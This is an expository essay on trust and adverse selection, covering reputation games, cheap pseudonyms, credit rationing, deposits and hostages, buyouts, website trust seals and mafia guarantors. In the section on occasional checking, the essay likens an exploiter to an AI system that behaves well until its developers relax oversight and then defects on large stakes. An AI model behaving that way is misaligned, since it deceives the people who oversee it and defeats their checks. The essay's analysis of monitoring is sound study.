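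Critics have objected to the word "signal" because a player who cooperates in Kydd's trial gains if his partner cooperates too, so the gesture is a gamble and he may lose nothing by it. The missile treaty fits this description, since both countries gave up weapons. The troop cuts would also be weaker evidence of good intentions if the government could no longer afford its army, since it might then have cut troops anyway. Poverty explains the loss of Eastern Europe less well, because an expansionist leader would have tried to keep that territory longest.

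Another difficulty is that almost any sequence of events fits some equilibrium of such a model, given suitable beliefs, so a good fit with the late 1980s is only weak evidence for the theory. The model also describes two players who learn about each other from their own dealings. But the withdrawal from Afghanistan was evidence of how Moscow would treat Afghanistan, and Washington could apply it to the West only by assuming that the same motives governed Moscow's policy there.

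### The enemy who behaves as a friend

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models relationships longer than two rounds, in which one person must decide whether to trust another whose motives she does not know. She can judge his reliability only by his actions. A friend is useful to her because he wants to be. An enemy is also useful at first, to keep her trust, and betrays her once the stakes are large enough to make it worthwhile.

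An online seller, for example, earns $5 on each $50 sale he honours and $50 on one he does not, and buyers abandon his account as soon as he cheats. If he expects twenty more such sales, his most profitable plan is to honour nineteen and cheat on the last, which brings him $145. Now a buyer places one unusually large order, which would also earn him a tenth of its price if he honoured it. If the order is for more than about $161, he earns more by cheating on it than by honouring it and keeping to his plan. If he expected a hundred more ordinary sales, the order would have to exceed about $606.

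A buyer checking a seller's record should therefore ask how large the past sales were. Two hundred honoured sales at $50 show that the seller will not steal $50 when he expects more business, but a patient bluffer would behave the same way. They are much weaker evidence about an order for $2,000. The seller's plans matter as much as his record, since a seller about to close his account has no later sales to lose by cheating.

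In Sobel's model, an enemy provides real services while he waits to cheat, so a long relationship can benefit the truster without a binding contract, even if it ends badly. If he honours nineteen sales that each gain a buyer $10 and then steals $50 from her, she is still $140 better off than if she had never dealt with him.

### Eight loans in a row

Economists have tested this reasoning in the laboratory with loans. The theory comes from *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982), which showed that a little uncertainty about a player's motives can make it worthwhile for him to build a reputation, even in a game with a known last round. In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model* (Camerer and Weigelt, 1988), one borrower met eight lenders in turn, and each lender knew how the borrower had treated the earlier ones.

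Schmidt's doctoral thesis, *Equilibrium in Dynamic Economic Models* (1994), reanalyses the data and gives the payoffs for one version. A lender earned 40 if the borrower repaid, lost 100 if he defaulted and earned 10 by refusing the loan. An ordinary borrower earned 60 by repaying, 150 by defaulting and 10 if refused. A third of the borrowers were honest, meaning that their payoffs made them prefer to repay.

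A lender breaks even when the chance of repayment is 11/14, or 79 per cent. With only one loan, ordinary borrowers would default, so only a third of borrowers would repay and lenders would refuse everybody. If everyone knew that the borrower was ordinary, eight loans would not help. He would default on the eighth, so the eighth lender would refuse. He would then have no reason to repay the seventh, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier loan.

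This chain breaks if the lenders are unsure of the borrower's type. The eighth lender lends only if she thinks the borrower is at least 79 per cent likely to be honest. An ordinary borrower can raise her estimate by repaying the seventh loan, as long as some ordinary borrowers default on it. Suppose 62 per cent of the borrowers who reach the seventh loan are honest, and just enough of the others repay it that 79 per cent of those who repay are honest. Then 62/79, or about 79 per cent, of the borrowers repay the seventh loan, which is the rate the seventh lender requires. By the same reasoning, each loan still to come multiplies the required estimate by 11/14.

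The table below gives the predictions for all eight loans when a third of borrowers are honest. The last column is for an ordinary borrower who has repaid every loan so far and has just received another.

| Loan | Lowest chance of honesty at which lending pays | Chance that an ordinary borrower defaults |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 0% |
| 2 | 18% | 0% |
| 3 | 24% | 0% |
| 4 | 30% | 19% |
| 5 | 38% | 35% |
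| 6 | 49% | 42% |
| 7 | 62% | 56% |
| 8 | 79% | 100% |

The first lender can safely lend to a borrower who is probably dishonest, because a dishonest borrower has too much to lose by defaulting so early. From the fifth loan on, lenders in equilibrium lend to borrowers with perfect records only 64 per cent of the time, which makes an ordinary borrower indifferent between repaying and defaulting.

After many repetitions, participants in Camerer and Weigelt's experiment behaved roughly as the theory predicts. Ordinary borrowers repaid early loans and defaulted more and more often as the end approached. But they repaid for longer and more often than predicted. Lenders also sometimes lent to a borrower who had already defaulted, which the theory rules out.

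Camerer and Weigelt explain the extra repayment by supposing that lenders already believed that about 17 per cent of ordinary borrowers would act honestly whatever the payoffs. In the version above, this belief raises the lenders' initial estimate of the chance that a borrower is honest from 33 to about 45 per cent, and moves the first predicted default from the fourth loan to the fifth. They got roughly the same 17 per cent in sessions where the share of honest borrowers was 33 per cent, 10 per cent and zero.

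Schmidt is less convinced by the number, which came from a single round of each version. When he used all the data, the size of the correction varied between versions with no consistent pattern. He also describes a retest by Neral and Ochs, who reduced what a borrower gained by defaulting. Oddly, the theory predicts that borrowers would default as often as before and that lenders would lend less often. Borrowers default just often enough to keep lenders undecided, and the lenders' payoffs have not changed. Lending falls because a borrower who is less tempted needs less reward for repaying. If defaulting paid 100 instead of 150, for instance, lending would fall from 64 to 44 per cent. Neral and Ochs found that neither prediction held. People do build reputations and exploit them near the end, but they do not seem to make the fine calculations the theory assumes.

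Schmidt also examines what happens if players sometimes make mistakes. If a cheque gets lost in the post, a lender who is nearly certain that the borrower is honest will put the missed payment down to bad luck, but she will treat the same lapse by a borrower with a poor record as proof of dishonesty. This leniency protects honest borrowers from accidents. It also means that an ordinary borrower with an excellent record can default once and still receive the next loan, so a bluffer can use up a very good reputation over several defaults.

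### What newcomers have to pay

A bad record deters cheating only if it follows the person who earned it. On many websites a seller can close an account after a fraud and open another in minutes. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) find that even where changing one's name is easy, people can cooperate a great deal if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established members until they have built a record.

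An established offerer might earn 10 from each promise he keeps and 60 from each one he breaks. If a new name costs nothing, he can earn 60 every time by cheating and then changing his name. If a new name brings dues of 50 or more, he gains nothing by cheating, because the dues cancel the extra 50. An honest newcomer pays the same dues and needs at least five trades to recover them. Somebody who expects to make only one or two sales, such as a breeder with a single litter, would lose money by joining.

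Cabral works out the same idea for loans. Suppose a borrower earns 0.2 on every loan of 1 that he repays, gains 1 by running off with it, and values money a year from now at 90 per cent of money today. With a full loan every year, his relationship with a lender is worth 2 to him. If he could run off and start again at once with another lender on the same terms, he would do so every year. Lenders can stop this by, for example, limiting newcomers to loans of 0.05 for the first six years. A new relationship is then worth about 1.1 to the borrower, a little over half of what an established one is worth. If it were worth noticeably more, running off with a full loan would be profitable. The first loans also have to be too small to be worth stealing. If newcomers could borrow 0.32, a borrower could run off with that sum every year, which is more than the 0.2 a year he earns by repaying full loans.

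In this model, small first loans work even though the lender learns nothing about the borrower from them. Every borrower has the same temptation, and the slow start matters because a borrower who loses one relationship has to start small again in the next. Kydd's trial, by contrast, is useful because the two types behave differently in it.

Friedman and Resnick prove that when many players meet at random, live for a limited time, can change their names and occasionally make mistakes, no equilibrium can sustain much more cooperation than making newcomers pay dues does. Some unfairness to honest newcomers is therefore unavoidable as long as names are disposable. A community could instead welcome newcomers and threaten to stop if anyone ever cheats. This would work if nobody broke a promise by accident, but in a large community somebody soon will, and the welcome would then end for everybody.

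Some of the suspicion of newcomers is also justified apart from deterrence, because some apparent newcomers are failed sellers using new names. In Cabral's model, sellers trade twice and change their names if the first sale goes wrong. Suppose that 100 sellers enter the market each year, half of them good, and that good sellers succeed nine times in ten and bad sellers five times in ten. Of last year's 100 entrants, 5 good sellers and 25 bad ones failed and now have new names. The unfamiliar names on the market therefore belong to 55 good sellers and 75 bad ones, so 42 per cent of them are good, compared with half of all sellers. Buyers will pay less for an unfamiliar name than they would if nobody could change names, and good sellers who have just arrived receive that lower price too.

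*Cheap Pseudonyms*, a set of University of Luxembourg lecture slides on Friedman and Resnick's paper, describes two ways to reduce this loss. One is to charge an entry fee for a name. The community can then trust newcomers from the start, since a cheat has to pay again for a new name, but the fee keeps out honest people who expect to gain too little to justify it. The other is to commit each person to a single name. An authority could issue everyone one free, irreplaceable name for a given market, using encryption so that not even the authority knows which name belongs to whom. This preserves privacy and removes the need for dues, but it works only if the authority can tell when it is dealing with the same person twice, and a bluffer who borrows someone else's identity can still start again.

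### Checking now and then

A track record is useful only if somebody checks whether each promise was kept, and checking takes effort. A buyer may need an expert to tell that a handbag is fake. In *The evolution of trust as a cognitive shortcut in repeated interactions*, Perret, Han and colleagues (2025) define trust as a decision to check less often, and ask whether it can survive among people who would exploit it.

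They simulate a population of 100 players who meet in pairs for an average of 50 rounds and copy the strategies that earn most. In one version, mutual cooperation earns each player 1, mutual defection earns nothing, and a player who exploits a cooperator gains 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Checking what the other player did lowers a player's payoff by 0.25. Some players always cooperate and some always defect. Others play "tit for tat", checking every round and copying the partner's last move. Trusting players start with tit for tat, but once they have seen three more cooperative moves than defections, they check only a quarter of the time. If they catch the partner defecting, they return to tit for tat permanently. Players using a fifth strategy exploit the trusting players by cooperating until they are trusted and then defecting in every round.

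Checking every round for 50 rounds costs 12.5, while a trusting player with a reliable partner spends about 3.7. Trusting players remained common over a wide range of checking costs and did better than any other strategy at moderate costs. Adding the trusting and exploiting strategies together increased cooperation at every checking cost Perret and colleagues tried in this version. When the checking cost was very high, players who always defected became the most common.

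Trust survived because exploiters gained too little by abusing it. An exploiter who has earned trust can abuse it for four rounds on average, including the one in which his partner catches him. He collects 8 points in those rounds and nothing afterward. Had he kept cooperating for the remaining 47 rounds, he could have earned up to 47 points.

If trusting players check only 4 per cent of the time, however, an exploiter lasts about 21 rounds and collects about 43 points, nearly as much as he would earn by staying honest. Perret and colleagues found that such infrequent checking reduced cooperation in the version of the game described here, but increased it in games where exploiters gain less from cooperators, because there the points saved on checking matter more than the losses.

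Occasional checking also has an advantage when players make mistakes. Two players who use tit for tat can fall into a long series of retaliations after one accidental defection, because each checks every round and answers in kind. A trusting player often misses the accident and keeps cooperating. Trust still helped cooperation when players made mistakes in up to 10 per cent of their moves, and in the version described here it helped most when the rate was 2 or 3 per cent.

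The simulation fixes the number of good moves that earn trust and the frequency of checks, and never lets a player regain lost trust. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiting strategy to an AI system that behaves well until its developers relax their oversight, and suggest calibrating the model to experiments on AI control. Such a system could choose when to defect, like Sobel's enemy, whereas the simulated exploiters defect as soon as they have earned trust. All 50 rounds are equally valuable, so they have no large stake to wait for. Against an exploiter who does, a truster would do better to check the few deals large enough to tempt him than to check a random quarter of all deals.

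## Contract terms that sort the pool

A truster who relies on track records has to wait while an offerer builds one. She can act sooner by setting terms that honest parties will accept and bluffers will refuse, which economists call screening. Badly chosen terms drive away honest parties and keep bluffers, and the best-known example is the interest rate on a loan.

### Why lenders refuse people who would pay more

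*Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) shows how charging more to cover the risk of default can backfire on a lender. A borrower whose project fails cannot repay, so the lender bears most of the loss. A higher interest rate therefore costs the borrower money only if the project succeeds, and it is the greatest burden for borrowers who expect to succeed.

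Suppose a lender offers a loan of 100 to each of 1,000 borrowers who look alike. Of these, 750 have safe projects that always bring in 120. The other 250 have risky projects that bring in 160 six times out of ten and nothing otherwise.

| Repayment due | Who borrows | Average collected per loan |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | Everyone | 99 |
| 120 | Everyone | 108 |
| 121 | Only the 250 risky borrowers | 72.6 |
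| 160 | Only the 250 risky borrowers | 96 |

At 121 the safe borrowers would lose money, so they leave. The lender then cannot recover the 100 she lends, even if she charges the risky borrowers everything their projects earn.

If the lender has enough money for only 600 loans, she will charge 120 and turn 400 people away. Some of those she refuses would agree to owe her 130, but she still says no because only a risky borrower would offer that. Stiglitz and Weiss call this credit rationing. Some applicants get loans while others who look identical do not, even if they offer to pay more. In their main model, all projects have the same average return and differ only in risk, and there too the safest borrowers leave first as the rate rises.

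Stiglitz and Weiss (1981) claim only that lenders may ration credit. Stiglitz (1995), in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing*, acknowledges later work showing that rationing disappears from the 1981 model if entrepreneurs sell shares instead of borrowing. An investor who owns shares gains from a large success, so a risky project is worth as much to her as a safe one with the same average return.

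A truster who pays for a promise improves the pool by paying more. With 600 honest parties and 400 bluffers, raising the payment from 10 to 46.7 lifts the honest share of the pool from 16 to 47 per cent. A higher interest rate has the opposite effect because it takes money from the offerer, while a higher payment gives him money. In both cases a small change in the terms would change the honest party's decision but not the bluffer's, because someone who never intends to repay doesn't care whether the rate is 10 per cent or 100.

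A useful contract term must make bluffing barely worthwhile at best while leaving honest parties well ahead. A penalty for breaking a promise can do this, but a fee for taking part does not.

### An experiment with three interest rates

Stiglitz and Weiss describe a second way a higher rate can harm the lender. A borrower who keeps less after repaying may take more risk with the money. Ordinary lending records mix this moral hazard with adverse selection, because each borrower repays at the same rate he accepted. Karlan and Zinman (2009), in *Observing Unobservables*, separated the two by working with a large South African lender that typically charged about 200 per cent a year on small loans without collateral.

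In 2003 the lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records. Each letter offered a randomly chosen rate, from 3.25 per cent a month up to the client's usual rate, which was at most 11.75 per cent. 5,028 clients applied and 4,348 got loans. After the lender approved a loan, a computer revealed the actual rate, which in 41 per cent of cases was lower than the rate in the letter. The lender also told 47 per cent of clients, again chosen at random, that they would keep the low rate on new loans for a year if they stayed in good standing.

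Borrowers who answered letters offering different rates but got the same contract differed only in the rate that had attracted them, so any gap in repayment between them came from selection. When borrowers answered letters offering the same rate but got different contracts, only their incentives differed, so any gap came from moral hazard.

The prospect of cheap future loans cut default by 13 to 21 per cent, depending on how Karlan and Zinman measured it. The evidence for selection was weaker. Each extra percentage point on the monthly interest rate offered in the letter was associated with a 0.7 percentage point increase in the share of loans that ended in collection, which averaged 12 per cent. That increase could easily be due to chance. The other measures of default also rose with the offered rate, but not by statistically significant amounts.

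Selection was hard to detect in this sample because the lender already knew these clients and had left out those with poor records. First-time borrowers at the same firm defaulted twice as often as repeat borrowers. The lender also mailed 8,000 letters to strangers on purchased lists, but only three people responded. The study is therefore weak evidence about a pool of strangers. Karlan and Zinman point out that a higher rate could attract both riskier people and people who plan to work harder, and that these effects could cancel out.

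The term that worked best was a reward that borrowers could collect only by repaying. A deposit creates the same incentive with the offerer's own money, and it can work even if the two sides never deal again.

### How large a deposit has to be

Suppose a truster pays 60 in advance and the offerer puts down a deposit that he loses if he does not perform. If someone can always tell whether he has performed, a deposit of 60 cancels a bluffer's gain, while an honest offerer loses only the use of the money until it is returned.

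If the judge misses 20 per cent of cheats, a bluffer loses his deposit only 80 per cent of the time, so the deposit has to be 60/0.8, or 75, to deter him. If the judge also wrongly penalizes 5 per cent of honest parties, each of them expects to lose 5 per cent of 75, or 3.75. An honest party whose performance costs 50 now gains 6.25 instead of 10, and one whose costs exceed 56.25 stays away.

In general, let *d* be the chance that the judge catches a cheat, *e* the chance that he penalizes an honest party, and *w* the payment. The deposit has to be *w*/*d*, so the judge's mistakes cost an honest party *we*/*d* on average. This is like a tax on the payment at the rate *e*/*d*, which is 6.25 per cent in this example.

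| Cheats caught | Honest parties wrongly penalized | Deposit needed for a payment of 60 | Honest party's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 60 | 0 |
| 80% | 5% | 75 | 3.75 |
| 50% | 5% | 120 | 6 |
| 20% | 5% | 300 | 15 |
| 20% | 20% | 300 | 60 |

No deposit can separate the two types if the judge penalizes them equally often, as in the last row. A fairly good judge can restart trade even with 400 honest parties and 600 bluffers, where it had stopped completely. If the judge catches 80 per cent of cheats and penalizes 5 per cent of honest parties, only honest parties make offers, and trusters bid the payment up to about 100. The deposit is then 125, and an honest party expects to keep about 94 before his own costs. Since nobody's costs exceed 80, all 400 honest parties trade.

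*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) reviews research on voluntary deposits, which game theorists call hostages. A hostage can bind the person who posts it, compensate the truster, or signal the poster's type. In the puppy sale, a deposit above $350 binds a seller who has a dog, but it takes at least $600 to keep out a seller who has none.

A deposit too small to deter anyone can still compensate the truster. If she pays 60 and receives a forfeited deposit of 40, a bluffer costs her 20 instead of 60, so her trust threshold falls from 0.6 to 1/3.

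Raub also explains why real deposits are usually modest. An honest party who can lose his deposit by accident will risk only so much. Someone who gains 10 from a deal, and would lose the deposit through bad luck one time in twenty, will not post more than 200.

### Honest parties without money

An honest roofer who needs an advance of 60 to buy tiles does not have 60 to lodge as a deposit, so a deposit requirement that keeps out bluffers also keeps him out.

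Stiglitz and Weiss find that demanding more collateral can worsen a pool of borrowers. Each borrower is safer to lend to when he has more to lose, but the people with the most to pledge tend to be less cautious, and some are rich because earlier gambles paid off. A higher requirement can therefore turn away poorer, more careful borrowers.

A bluffer may likewise be able to fund a deposit with money from his earlier victims. Suppose the deposit is 40 and the payment is still 60. Half of the 600 honest parties cannot raise 40, while all 400 bluffers can and still gain 20 each. The honest share of offers falls from 60 to 43 per cent. The truster still does better than before, because the forfeited deposits lower her threshold to one-third, but the 300 honest parties shut out by the deposit are worse off.

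### When nobody can tell whether he performed

A roofer who leaves out a hidden layer may be out of reach by the time the roof leaks. If only one bad roof in ten leaks while he is still within reach, the deposit would have to be 600 to offset a payment of 60. If one good roof in fifty also leaks in that time, an honest roofer expects to lose 12 from his deposit, which is more than the 10 he would earn from the job.

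A warranty has a related weakness in that it can sort good sellers from bad only if both are still in business when refunds come due. Suppose a good washing machine has a one in twenty chance of breaking down in its first year, and a bad one has a one in two chance. A promise to refund 100 for a breakdown in that year costs the seller of good machines 5 per machine on average and the seller of bad ones 50. That difference can discourage bad sellers from offering the warranty, but a seller who plans to disappear can offer any warranty he likes because he won't be there to pay.

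### Who holds the deposit

A deposit also gives its holder something to steal. The economist David Friedman, in *The Hostage Problem*, imagines a buyer who orders a hundred bushels of rice for delivery in a month. The seller, fearing that the buyer will change his mind, asks for part of the price in advance. This gives the seller a new reason to break the contract, since he can keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. If the seller pays a deposit instead, the buyer has a new reason to refuse delivery.

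Friedman's solution is to pledge something precious to the giver but useless to the holder. In his example, the buyer's eldest son stays with the seller as a guest until the buyer has accepted the rice and paid.

But the holder may also be reluctant to harm a hostage that is useless to him. In the English civil war of the twelfth century, the baron John Marshal promised King Stephen that he would surrender Newbury Castle if no relief came within three days, and gave his son William as a hostage. John used the time to bring in supplies and troops. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John replied that he still had the hammer and anvil to make more sons. Stephen had overestimated what William was worth to his father. He had nothing to gain by carrying out the threat, and he let the boy live.

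Firms face the same problem in a milder form. The economist Oliver Williamson brought the idea of hostages into the study of commercial contracts in *Credible Commitments* (1983). In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), he argues that firms hold contracts together mainly through their own arrangements rather than the courts. He calls the danger that the holder will keep the hostage the "expropriation hazard".

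A hostage can work even if the other party does not hold it. In one of Raub's examples, an employer hesitates to train a new employee who might leave, and the employee buys a house near the office. The employer cannot take the house, but leaving would mean moving again. The house also makes it harder for the employee to leave if the employer breaks its promises.

A seller who deposits $600 with the buyer of a $600 puppy has in effect agreed to payment on delivery. This removes the bluffer's gain, but the seller must now trust the buyer. The better arrangement depends on which side is easier to hold to its word. A roofer can disappear more easily than a homeowner, whose house stays where it is, so it makes sense for the roofer to do more of the trusting.

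The two sides can also divide the risk by splitting the job into stages. If the roof takes five stages, each costing the roofer 10 and earning him 12 when he finishes it, he never has more than 10 at stake. The homeowner pays only for finished stages, but if he stops after four, the incomplete roof may be of little use to her.

### Letting each type choose its own contract

A truster who is willing to deal with both types can offer a set of contracts, which economists call a menu, and let people choose. In an example from Rasmusen, an employer cannot see workers' ability. Nine in ten workers have low ability and produce 10 half the time and nothing otherwise. The rest have high ability and always produce 10. Low-ability workers will take the job only if it pays at least 3 on average, and high-ability workers only if it pays at least 2.

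The employer offers a choice between a flat wage of 3 and a wage of 3 paid only when output is 10. A low-ability worker would average 1.5 under the conditional wage, so he takes the flat one. A high-ability worker gets 3 either way, so he is willing to take the conditional wage. Under this menu, each type prefers some contract to staying out, and neither prefers the contract meant for the other.

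Sorting earns the employer nothing extra here, since he makes an average of 2.5 per worker with either the menu or the flat wage. A menu is useful when the truster would treat the types differently, for example by asking one roofer to replace a roof and another to patch it. A menu can sort people like the less able workers in the "Participation" experiment, who had an honest option worth taking. A man with no puppy has no such option, so a menu works against him only if it contains nothing he wants.

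Competition can undo this kind of sorting, as Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz showed for insurance in 1976. In their model, insurers offer full cover at a high price and partial cover at a low one. High-risk customers choose full cover, while low-risk customers accept partial cover to avoid paying the high-risk price. The sorting therefore leaves low-risk customers worse off, and if there are enough of them, a rival can attract everybody with a single policy.

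The same thing can happen in a trade of trust. In the earlier example, the signal cost an honest party 25 and a bluffer 100, while performing cost 50 and was worth 100. Suppose that 90 per cent of offerers are honest and that the signal is an audit, whose cost to each type is proportional to its length.

- Trusters who insist on the full audit pay 100, which only honest parties find worthwhile. Each honest party keeps 25.
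- A rival who drops the audit attracts everyone, as before. Competition raises the payment to 90, which leaves honest parties with 40.
- Another rival offers 96 for an audit 8 per cent as long. Honest parties would keep 44 instead of 40, so they switch. Bluffers would keep 88 instead of 90, so they stay where they are, and the truster who pays 90 is left with nobody but bluffers.

When the truster who pays 90 gives up, the bluffers move to the short audit, where they still make 88. What the parties there offer is then worth 90 on average but costs 96, so the short audit fails too. Rasmusen notes that the insurance model can also lack an equilibrium. The prediction depends on how far ahead trusters look, because a rival who foresaw this failure would never propose the short audit, and the plain offer of 90 would survive.

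If fewer than three-quarters of offerers are honest, sorting is safe from the first rival, because honest parties then do better with the audit. A deposit with a perfect judge is safe whatever the share of honest offerers, because it leaves the honest party with 50, and a truster who also accepts bluffers cannot match that without losing money.

### Buying out the worst sellers

Somebody could pay bluffers to leave instead of designing terms they refuse. *Overcoming Adverse Selection* (Tirole, 2011) studies this idea for financial markets that have frozen, as some did in 2008. Firms need to sell old assets of hidden quality to pay for new projects. If buyers fear that the assets are bad, the price falls too low to finance any projects, including good ones.

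In a simple version of his model, 1,000 firms each own an asset worth between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. A project costs 0.3 and brings its owner a net gain of 0.2. At a price of 0.3, every firm whose asset is worth up to 0.5 would sell, because the project makes up for the loss on the asset. But those assets are worth only 0.25 on average, so no private buyer will pay 0.3 and nobody sells.

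Now the government offers 0.3 for each asset. The 100 firms with assets worth less than 0.1 accept. The next 400 firms have assets worth 0.3 on average, so private buyers will pay that price and trade resumes. All 500 projects go ahead, for a total gain of 100. The government pays 30 for assets worth 5, so it loses 25, which goes to the firms.

Tirole proves that the government must always overpay for the assets it buys. Firms foresee that the market will recover once the worst assets have left it, so they hold out unless the government matches the later market price. Tirole notes that Britain's 2008 rescue fits this pattern, because mostly weaker banks took part while stronger ones such as Barclays raised money privately.

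Philippon and Skreta reach a different conclusion about the best method in *Optimal Interventions in Markets with Adverse Selection*. They find that programmes that attract all banks do better than those that attract only troubled ones, and that the government should guarantee new borrowing instead of buying assets. Tirole attributes the difference to their assumption that investors can see only a firm's total return, which rules out separate purchases of old assets.

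The scheme does not carry over well to bluffers. With 600 honest parties and 400 bluffers, removing 250 of the bluffers would raise the payment to 80 and bring every honest party back. But a bluffer who stayed would then earn 80, so he would have to receive 80 to leave. The buyout would cost 20,000 and add about 9,200 in gains from trade. Honest parties would also want the money, since performing would leave them with only 80 minus their costs. Tirole's model avoids this problem because a firm that sells its asset to the government still carries out its project.

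A buyout would also attract people who had never been in the market. In the hypothetical town, 30 residents placed false advertisements for puppies, but all 1,000 could claim they had been about to. Tirole finds a similar effect among firms, where the prospect of a rescue always reduces the incentive to create good assets. A government that could commit in advance would offer less, but once the market has frozen it wants to pay more, and firms know this.

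Paying people to leave is more likely to work when they must give up something that is hard to replace. Once a bank sells a bad loan, later buyers won't be offered that loan. But a bluffer who is paid to stop making false promises can start again the next day under another name, so the payment adds to what he can earn by bluffing.

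## Third parties who vouch

A deposit protects a truster only if a third party can hold the money and judge whether the offerer performed. A third party can also vouch for an offerer beforehand. It may check the offerer's type, as a professional grader checks a baseball card, or promise to punish the offerer or compensate the truster if the offerer cheats. The truster then has to judge the third party instead of the offerer, which is usually easier because the third party vouches for many people and would lose business if it became known for vouching for bluffers.

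### Akerlof's list

Akerlof ends his paper on used cars with institutions that counteract doubts about quality. A guarantee moves the risk from the buyer to the seller. A brand name lets a disappointed buyer retaliate by buying less of the brand, and firms often put an old name on a new product to reassure buyers. Chains work similarly. Akerlof observes that American chain restaurants are mostly on highways between cities, where few customers are local. A traveller who will never return to one restaurant can still stop eating at the chain. Akerlof's last example is licensing, which certifies that a doctor or barber has reached a certain level of skill.

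Vouching can also be a business. Akerlof says that people who can identify and guarantee good cars may earn up to the difference between what a car is worth to its buyer and what it is worth to its owner. In India, he writes, founders of new companies turned to managing agencies because investors trusted the agencies' names. If few firms have such a name, he notes, they can charge a monopoly price for it.

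The certifier's fee can absorb most of the benefit of certification. Take the 600 honest parties and 400 bluffers whose market settled at a payment of 46.7. Suppose a single certifier can tell them apart at no cost and sells certificates only to honest parties, so trusters pay 100 to anyone who has one. If he charges a fee *f*, honest parties whose costs are below 100 − *f* buy a certificate. He earns most at a fee of 50, when 375 people buy and he takes 18,750, almost exactly what the bluffers took before. The honest parties keep about 9,400 in total, compared with 8,200 before. If competition among certifiers drove the fee to zero, all 600 honest parties would trade and keep 36,000.

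### Trust seals on websites

Real certifiers have to pay for their checks, so one that is paid only when it issues a certificate has a reason to check lightly. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, studied two organisations, TRUSTe and BBBOnLine, that sold websites a seal to display to visitors.

Requiring a certificate can raise the share of bluffers among the offerers a truster meets. Like a statement, a certificate multiplies the odds that an offerer is honest by the rate at which honest parties have it divided by the rate at which bluffers have it. If bluffers obtain it at a higher rate, this ratio is below 1 and the certificate lowers the odds, however rare bluffers are.

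Edelman tested this condition on about 500,000 of the most popular websites. He measured trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited sites automatically. The software gave each sign-up form its own email address to count the junk mail that followed, and installed each download on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board.

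| Sites | Number | Untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With TRUSTe's seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without TRUSTe's seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With BBBOnLine's privacy seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |

About 17 in every 10,000 trustworthy sites had TRUSTe's seal, compared with 38 in every 10,000 untrustworthy ones. The odds that a site was trustworthy were about 17 to 1 for sites with the seal, compared with 39 to 1 for all sites.

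Edelman controlled for a site's traffic and for whether its address ended in .com or .org, because popular or commercial sites might be more likely both to buy a seal and to fail the tests. The gap in failure rates between sites with and without seals remained. It also remained, at about half the size, when he compared only sites that offered downloads or email forms and so had more ways to fail.

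BBBOnLine, which belonged to the Better Business Bureau, admitted only members of a local bureau with a satisfactory record of handling complaints. Its better result is based on only three failures. Edelman's estimates of its effect were positive across all sites and negative among sites with downloads or forms, and none was statistically significant. Its stricter checks limited its size. It had issued only 631 certificates, had a backlog of applications, and later closed the programme to new applicants.

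A seal sold with little checking is worth more to bluffers than to honest sites. Suppose each extra customer the seal brings in is worth $10 to an honest site and $60 to a bluffer. If the seal costs $6,000 a year, the honest site needs 600 extra customers a year to recover the cost, and the bluffer needs only 100. TRUSTe charged up to $7,999 a year and relied mainly on applicants' own assessments and users' complaints. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change its practices.

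The bluffers also needed the honest members, who gave the seal its good reputation. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 failed the tests, but 3.4 per cent of its 1,554 members in January 2006 did. Edelman suggests that users were slow to notice the decline, which let later members profit from the reputation of earlier ones. SiteAdvisor had tested the sites only recently, so his figures assume that each site's conduct stayed the same over those years.

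TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, replying that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to change something first. It acknowledged that it would err toward rating companies as trustworthy, but said SiteAdvisor sometimes erred the other way.

TRUSTe also answered Edelman's complaints about four sites he had named in a web post, *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. One was Maxmoolah, which offered "free" gifts. In testing, its sign-up form brought 485 emails a week. TRUSTe said that Maxmoolah and another of the four had left the programme, and that a third had never held a seal and was listed because of a database error. The fourth, Webhancer, made tracking software that Edelman had seen install itself without consent. It kept its seal but would have to submit the software to a new programme. Edelman responded that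 Maxmoolah had held its seal for at least 13 months.

Rejecting 12 per cent of applicants did not make TRUSTe's seal a reliable sign of trustworthiness. If every rejected applicant was untrustworthy, along with 5.4 per cent of those accepted, then about 17 per cent of all applicants were untrustworthy, nearly seven times the rate among sites without the seal. TRUSTe would have caught about seven in ten of the untrustworthy applicants, but so many applied that the sites it accepted would still have been less trustworthy on average than the web at large.

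TRUSTe may also have aimed to reform companies rather than certify only good ones. In a comment below the reply, Carolyn Hodge wrote on its behalf that Edelman's job was to weed out bad companies, while TRUSTe's was to make companies change. A programme with that aim has reason to admit doubtful companies, but shoppers may take its seal as an endorsement.

Akerlof's remedies of guarantees and brand names did little here. Under TRUSTe's terms, users were not to rely on its certificates, so the seal was no guarantee. Shoppers could not easily punish the brand either, because few could trace junk mail to the site that caused it. Edelman proposes making certifiers liable for certificates they issue carelessly and publishing the complaints they receive.

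### The guarantor who needs distrust

Where nobody trusts the courts, an outsider can vouch for a seller by threatening to punish him if he cheats. In *Mafia*, Gambetta (2000) argues that the Sicilian mafia grew out of such a setting and turned distrust into a business. His main evidence on how a mafioso guarantees a sale comes from Naples, where a coachman complained in 1863 that he had bought a terrible horse. The coachman's protector, a camorrista (the Neapolitan equivalent of a mafioso), had controlled the horse market, checked the sales and taken a tip from both buyers and sellers, but he was now in jail.

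The buyer paid the guarantor to avoid a bad horse. Gambetta offers two explanations for why the seller tipped the guarantor too. The seller may have paid to be believed, because without the guarantor the buyer might have been too afraid to buy. Or, since all sellers looked equally untrustworthy, he may have paid the guarantor to send the buyer to him instead of to a rival.

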